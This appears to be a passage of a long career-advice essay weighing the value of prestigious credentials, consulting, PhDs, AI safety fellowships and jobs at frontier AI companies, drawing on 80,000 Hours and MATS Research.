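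That is a very large effect from changing one name, but it will apply to few people's careers. Smith earned his fame through decades of his own research, which gives reviewers some reason to expect good work. A graduate who joins a famous firm mostly borrows other people's reputation, which may count for much less. In *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review*, Nielsen, Baker and colleagues (2021) asked 4,147 scientists in six disciplines to rate abstracts and varied the status of the author's university and country. They found only weak evidence that either changed the ratings.

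Other experiments have found larger effects. The review article *The present and future of peer review* describes a computing conference where reviewers who could see names and affiliations were more likely to recommend papers from famous authors, top universities and top companies. It concludes that such biases depend heavily on context. Similarly, a prestigious name on a job application may impress one employer but mean little to another.

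### Who gains from a well-known employer

People who do not yet have a strong signal gain the most from prestige. An applicant with an unremarkable degree and no known employer is in the bottom row of the table, where even a capable person may never get a trial. 80,000 Hours advises students to consider a consulting internship even if they don't think consulting is their best option, because it is a good credential when applying for other jobs before graduation. An internship also takes months instead of years. 80,000 Hours has met people with PhDs from top programmes in relevant fields who thought they needed some time in consulting, and it thinks such people rarely do.

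A degree can be worth the delay for the same reason. 80,000 Hours points out that Americans who finish college earn around 50 per cent more than those who stop after high school, and suggests that finishing can be worthwhile even for someone with a short time horizon. Some of that difference must come from the kind of people who finish college, so the degree itself probably raises earnings by less than 50 per cent.

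80,000 Hours thinks consulting helps most with practical roles in government or operations, the work of keeping an organisation running. There are more direct ways into both, such as working in operations at a good technology startup, so consulting makes most sense for people who can't find a good direct opening or who particularly value flexibility. The case for consulting is stronger in Europe than in the United States, because Europe has fewer good startup jobs and its government posts have less influence over emerging technologies.

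People who plan to earn to give need a job that leads to other well-paid jobs. Consulting does this well, although 80,000 Hours notes that a good hedge fund offers similar career capital and much higher potential earnings. Global health and the campaign to end factory farming are more short of money than 80,000 Hours' top problem areas, so donations are more valuable there. Global health also depends less on unusual expertise, and consulting experience could help someone enter the meat alternatives industry.

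Individual fit can outweigh all of this. Someone who could be a star at a consultancy and become a partner unusually quickly has a much better reason to go, although they might also rise quickly elsewhere. 80,000 Hours suggests that consultants look for something more direct after two or three years, but those in the top tenth of their cohort, or who still need savings, have a reason to stay longer. 80,000 Hours has also advised people who learn faster with the stability and established processes of a large organisation, and adds that large employers are less likely to run out of money or to be badly dysfunctional.

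Consulting's prestige is worth less to aspiring entrepreneurs. 80,000 Hours often meets people who choose BCG or McKinsey to prepare for entrepreneurship, and tells them that working at a startup would prepare them better and win them more respect in the technology sector.

### Kate and the opposite error

Kate made the mistake that Ngo feared more. She hit a ceiling at her first nonprofit and wishes she had started in the corporate sector. 80,000 Hours reports that nonprofit leaders often recommend training elsewhere before joining the sector. It also warns that someone who goes a couple of years without progress loses more than the work of those years, because they also take longer to become most effective.

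Kate's story is a single case, which 80,000 Hours chose to introduce a chapter on investing in yourself. The guide doesn't say what the nonprofit did, which skills she lacked or what she went on to achieve, and nobody can know how her career would have gone if she had taken the jobs in the other order. Her judgement deserves some weight, as does Lewis Bollard's opposite judgement that his year at Bain taught him few useful skills. But even if Kate is right that she started in the wrong place, a faster-growing nonprofit might have helped her as much as the corporate job did.

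## Which credentials matter in AI safety, and can its own prestigious jobs mislead?

AI safety is research and policy work that aims to stop advanced AI from causing catastrophes. Its employers care less about famous names than about whether someone they trust has worked with the applicant. MATS Research, which trains early-career researchers by pairing them with mentors, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in the last quarter of 2025. The interviewees said they learned far more from having worked with someone, or from a respected colleague's strong endorsement, than from credentials, interviews or even publications.

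The main reason is a shortage of supervisors. A senior researcher can guide only a few juniors before the quality of the work falls, so organisations look for people who need little guidance, and they need to avoid bad hires. A reference helps only if the reader knows the referee's standards. Employers gave little weight to ordinary academic letters, because professors routinely call their students brilliant. They wanted structured evaluations from known safety researchers, covering qualities such as speed, independence and "research taste" (the ability to pick promising questions).

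MATS Research describes its report as a synthesis of impressions rather than a quantitative study. It chose the organisations itself and did few interviews about governance, the field's term for policy and regulation. It also has an interest in its conclusion that fellowships like its own are crucial to hiring, though the shortage of supervisors makes that conclusion plausible. An endorsement is itself a credential, so the finding about endorsements concerns which credentials work best.

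Newcomers first have to find someone willing to work with them. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had recently chosen people for a new team, told Transformer for *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that he had to vet strangers, and that it was "so much easier" to take someone he already knew. A well-known degree or employer may still help at this stage. Some employers told MATS Research that they would like four-week work trials, which would let them screen four or five times as many candidates. Others found even a three-month fellowship too short to show whether a researcher could work independently or did well only under close supervision.

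Experience in an ordinary technology company also counts for some jobs. Engineers who build safety research into a commercial AI model have to improve one part of its behaviour without making the rest worse. According to MATS Research, this takes skills usually developed over years in industry, and the companies fill most of these posts from their own engineering staff. A few years at a large software firm may be the direct route to such a post.

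### Who needs a PhD

Whether a PhD matters in AI safety depends on the job. According to 80,000 Hours' career review *AI safety technical research*, most engineers who carry out other people's research plans do not need one, and often learn more by working in software or machine learning. Most research leads, who choose the questions and direct a team, have a PhD, although some were promoted from engineering roles. Professors need one. In theoretical research, a PhD in mathematics or computer science is common but not always necessary.

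Daniel Ziegler became a research engineer without a PhD, according to 80,000 Hours' 2026 guide. He could already program when he left college, and he emailed Dario Amodei, then a leading researcher at OpenAI, to ask how best to enter the field. He and a housemate then spent six weeks reading 20 to 30 papers and practising writing the main algorithms themselves. Ziegler also put projects on GitHub that employers could inspect. OpenAI's safety team hired him. 80,000 Hours thinks this route saved him at least several years.

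Ziegler published research on AI alignment as early as 2019, when the field was much smaller. 80,000 Hours estimated that even in 2022 only about 300 people worldwide were doing technical work on existential risks from AI. Competition has grown, and coding projects may now be weaker evidence of an applicant's ability. The career review reports that Google DeepMind's rough test for research engineers was whether they could reproduce a typical machine learning paper in a few hundred hours. AI agents can now do much of that coding, so applicants may also have to show that they can judge the result. Employers told MATS Research that junior engineers often accept poor AI-written code that experienced engineers would reject. These employers expected to need fewer juniors for routine technical work within two to five years.

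Bilal Chughtai accepted an offer to do a PhD in cosmology, mostly because he did not know what else to do. The degree did not lead anywhere he wanted to go, and he left after a week. He took a job that improved his programming, studied machine learning on the side and did a series of fellowships. These led to a job at Google DeepMind in interpretability, the study of how AI models work internally. According to 80,000 Hours, he applied for PhDs again several years later, this time in machine learning, so his case is not an argument against PhDs in general.

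Like the guide's other examples, Ziegler and Chughtai are selected success stories. There are more formal routes now. cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026) lists funded or free programmes for outsiders, most of which say they require neither a PhD nor publications in machine learning. Selectors may still consider these. The career review says that having a PhD, or being the sort of person who could get one, helps to show that an applicant suits the work.

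### Is there still time for one?

A PhD is a much longer detour than two years in consulting. The median US doctorate across all fields takes 5.7 years from the start of the programme. By the detour calculation used for consulting, a five-year PhD with no impact along the way has to double a person's later output to break even within ten years of starting.

Few PhDs in AI safety would have no impact, though. If a student does a fraction u of the useful work they would have done in a direct job, a PhD lasting d years out of a horizon of T years pays when the later gain g satisfies

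g > d(1 − u)/(T − d).

The table gives the required gain for a five-year PhD.

| Time horizon | No useful work during the PhD | Half as much as in a direct job | 80 per cent as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 years | 250% | 125% | 50% |
| 10 years | 100% | 50% | 20% |
| 20 years | 33% | 17% | 7% |

The choice of topic and supervisor therefore matters as much as the date when AI transforms the world. The 80,000 Hours career review takes a similar position, arguing that the decision "doesn't depend (much) on timelines". According to the review, people spend the first years of any career largely learning, and a student with a good mentor and topic could do research as useful as an early job elsewhere. The review also says that a person's fit for a role probably matters more than the delay, and that a student can drop out if AI advances faster than expected.

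The 2026 guide sets a higher bar for preparation that delays a person's impact if they expect radical change within five years. This mostly doesn't conflict with the review, which describes a PhD that need not delay impact. But the review also assumed a longer horizon, calling it plausible that transformative AI would arrive by the end of the 2030s.

More recent forecasts give much shorter timelines. In May 2026, Todd said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that forecasters with good records gave about a 10 per cent chance that AI would begin to automate AI research that year. He also cited Jack Clark of Anthropic, who put the chance at 60 per cent by the end of 2028. A student who started a typical PhD in autumn 2026 would finish in about 2032.

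Such a forecast still leaves a large chance of a long horizon. Suppose there is a 60 per cent chance that a person's work matters for only three more years and a 40 per cent chance that it matters for 20. Someone who does a five-year PhD with no useful output loses three years of work in the first case and five in the second, or 3.8 on average. The gain applies only in the second case, to the 15 years after graduation, or six years on average. The required gain is therefore 3.8/6, or 63 per cent. Using the average horizon of 9.8 years would give 104 per cent, which is too high because it counts five lost years even in the case where only three matter.

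The calculation gives every year equal weight. 80,000 Hours expects the most important moments to come when companies deploy very advanced systems or governments sign major treaties, and advises people to be in the best position they can before then. If each of the three years in the short scenario counted double, the required gain would rise to 93 per cent. A student could lower the required gain by working on a safety problem from the start.

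### Degrees and experience in policy

Policy employers want candidates who combine knowledge of policy with direct government experience, which neither a technical degree nor a well-known company provides. MATS Research identified this combination as the main gap among governance candidates. Many technically strong candidates did not know which agencies exist, how Congress differs from the executive branch or how officials make rules. People learn much of this by working in government, so employers wanted training programmes to place people in congressional offices, agencies and think tanks. They considered such placements far more valuable than policy projects done in isolation.

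Fellowships offer one way to get that experience. Rashida Polk moved from nursing into technology policy through the Horizon Fellowship. Her nursing background was an advantage because her policy work concerned pandemics and risky virus research. 80,000 Hours says that people who already have a graduate degree or long work experience can usually move into policy after several months of reading and networking.

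Newcomers with weaker backgrounds have a harder time getting into policy work. 80,000 Hours lists fellowships, jobs with politicians, think-tank posts and entry-level government jobs as the standard routes. Those who can't get any of these may need one or two years of preparation. Most commonly they go to graduate school, which can also bring contacts, for example at Georgetown University in Washington. So the guide treats a policy degree more as a common fallback than as a general requirement.

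Published work can partly substitute for experience at a famous employer. Jeffrey Ding translated Chinese articles about AI for a newsletter that reached 17,000 subscribers, and he later testified to the US Senate, though he also has the credential of being an assistant professor. Other credentials appeal to only some people. Working for a politician is prestigious, but it associates a person with one party, and the employers MATS Research interviewed valued people who could build relationships across party lines.

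Academic credentials may matter more to the public than inside the field. Transformer argues that peer review and long training, though slow, earn scientists public trust, and that AI safety researchers gave up some of that trust when they built their own institutions. A well-known safety researcher's recommendation may decide who gets a job at a nonprofit, but a legislator may never have heard of the researcher or the person hired.

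### How the field makes its own prestige

AI safety now has its own selective institutions. According to Transformer, applications to MATS rose roughly twentyfold in three years, and admission is now nearly as competitive as at Harvard. A MATS fellowship involves months of relevant work with a mentor, so it is better evidence that someone can do AI safety work than a year at an unrelated firm. But as MATS becomes more prestigious, people may apply for the prestige, as students do with consultancies.

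Critics inside the field worry that its fellowships draw people towards research when other work needs them more. By one count in August 2025, only three of the more than 20 full-time fellowships for people entering AI safety were for people who did not want to be researchers. Applicants can come to see research as the approved way in and spend months applying for places they are unlikely to get. Someone who narrowly misses a research fellowship might be exceptional at advocacy or government work. The critics also think fellowships give researchers an easy way to prove their commitment, which later helps them compete with outsiders for management jobs.

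The critics illustrated this with two candidates for a senior management post, a researcher who had done MATS and a technology manager with an MBA. An experienced hiring manager replied that, given only this information, the researcher would be the better choice. The hiring manager argued that technical people can learn to manage, but an MBA graduate can't easily learn enough about the technical work to set priorities. The hiring manager also said candidates who care about the mission have little trouble showing it.

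That is a reasonable defence for jobs that involve directing research, but it is weaker for finance, recruitment or communications, where technical knowledge matters less. The same manager said that employers understand what success at MATS looks like, but could also think of four good hires with less familiar backgrounds. The manager conceded that the organisation might well have missed two or three of them if the person reading their CVs had not recognised what made them stand out.

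Todd told Qureshi that many organisations now report their biggest staff shortages in operations, such as management, accounting and hiring, and that communications and policy also need people. He thinks people from business or almost any other field may already have the skills for operations. Some organisations are reluctant to give this work to beginners because doing it badly can harm the whole organisation. An ordinary corporate job can therefore be better preparation for these posts than a more prestigious research fellowship.

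AI safety is a small field, so its judgements are less independent than they look. Transformer reports that a small group of donors with ties to effective altruism funds much of the training and many of the organisations that hire the trainees. The largest donor, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), funds MATS and is also Transformer's main funder. Researchers, grant-makers and company staff in the San Francisco area are often friends, partners or former colleagues. Endorsements from this circle may be well informed, but several of them may rest on the same person's opinion.

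### Frontier AI companies

The most prestigious employers in the field are the companies that build the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The usual argument against consulting does not apply to them, because their staff gain knowledge and contacts directly relevant to AI safety. 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, substantially updated in August 2024) describes these jobs as among the best ways to gain career capital specific to AI. Employees work with the newest models, meet many of the people who will shape the technology and leave with an impressive employer on their CV.

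The objection is that the job may make the problem worse as well as take time away from direct work. 80,000 Hours thinks most roles at these companies speed up the development of dangerous systems and leave less time to make them safe. If each year of a two-year detour did half as much harm as a year of direct work does good, the gain needed to justify it over a ten-year horizon would rise from 25 to 38 per cent. Nobody can measure that harm precisely, and people who want the job have a reason to underestimate it.

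80,000 Hours therefore distinguishes between roles. It recommends considering jobs in safety research, information security and the policies that govern how a company releases its models, and thinks some of these jobs are among the most useful anywhere. It advises people to avoid jobs in making models more powerful, and in sales, marketing or fundraising, unless they trust the company's leadership enough to be enthusiastic about its success. The two kinds of work can overlap. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's judgements of their answers, made models easier to control but arguably also sped up the whole industry.

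Experts disagreed about whether people should take jobs that advance AI capabilities to gain skills. For *Anonymous advice*, 80,000 Hours asked 22 people it considered well informed and received 11 replies. One respondent thought the skills a junior employee gained would probably do more good than their contribution to capabilities would do harm. Another noted that about 6,000 authors had attended NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, in 2021, so one more person would add only 1/6,000 to the total. This understates the effect of someone good enough for a frontier company, whose work is likely to matter more than the average author's. Other respondents thought the harm of hastening dangerous AI outweighed any benefit from the skills gained.

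80,000 Hours also rejects the common defence that someone else would do the job anyway. A company usually offers a job to the person it expects to do it best, so if the work is harmful, the person hired will probably do more harm than the runner-up would have.

### Whether the job changes the employee

Some experts who favoured these jobs still worried that they could distort people's judgement. The respondent who thought juniors should often accept such jobs said that people at companies advancing AI capabilities tend to have, or develop, the view that making AI safe will be fairly easy, and attributed this largely to motivated reasoning and conformity. Another expert could imagine someone joining to learn, making friends there and becoming convinced that the risk was overblown, without hearing an argument that would have persuaded them at the start.

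Holly Elmore, who campaigns against training larger models before anyone knows they are safe, takes this much further. In *Selling out to AI companies is bad. Period. You will be corrupted*, Elmore (2025) told employees to quit. She accepted that joining made some sense when the companies were small, but thought that one newcomer could not influence a company of a thousand people with obligations to investors, and that the company would influence the newcomer instead. People who work at these companies, or hope to, also become less willing to criticise them in public.

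People who replied to Elmore called this overstated. One said it did not match their impression of people in the movement, and that people seeking jobs in AI policy faced more pressure to keep quiet. This person also thought company experience gives people more expertise and a better platform for warnings. Another reader took no side on whether to join but suggested precautions, such as living well below one's salary, keeping friends outside the company and announcing in advance what would make one leave.

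Neither side has data on how often employees change their minds, or why. Some employees have clearly kept their independence. 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?* cites Jade Leung, who led governance at OpenAI and is now chief technology officer of the UK government's AI Security Institute, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and founded the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. But people who gradually stopped worrying are harder to notice than people who leave and speak out. The companies can also restrict what employees say without changing what they believe. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that the company's review of papers and blog posts affected which projects researchers were willing to start.

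Pay at these companies is high and often rewards people for staying through the first few years, which can make it hard to leave. Owning shares can also reduce the value of the credential. 80,000 Hours warns that governments and independent evaluators may hesitate to hire people who would be judging a company they still own shares in. Until May 2024, OpenAI used financial incentives to get departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it.

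The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's move to Anthropic raised the same issue. *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025) explained that he would help design the character of Claude, the company's AI model. He already had a strong reputation after nearly seven years at the grant-maker, and he took the job mainly for its impact. According to *The moral critic of the AI industry*, Elmore responded "Sellout", although Carlsmith had written at length about the danger of the technology that companies like Anthropic were building. Readers of Carlsmith's piece debated whether he should accept shares. One pointed out that a warning may be more credible when it goes against the speaker's financial interests, but still thought it better to have no visible conflict when making public statements.

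As of 2026, 80,000 Hours calls employment at frontier AI companies "a more difficult question" in its new guide, and puts more emphasis on startups that apply existing AI to important problems. *What should you do next?*, its page for people already at frontier companies, says they have expertise and influence "that may disappear soon". Anyone who joins mainly for experience to use elsewhere therefore has to plan when to leave.

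80,000 Hours discloses its ties to the AI industry. Holden Karnofsky, whose writing it recommends on what AI companies can do to reduce risk, co-founded 80,000 Hours' largest funder and is married to Anthropic's president. In November, Williams (2026) complained of similar ties across the whole movement in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*. A person deciding whether to join an AI company can reduce the influence of these ties by asking people whose income and friendships do not depend on such companies, including some who turned down a job at one.
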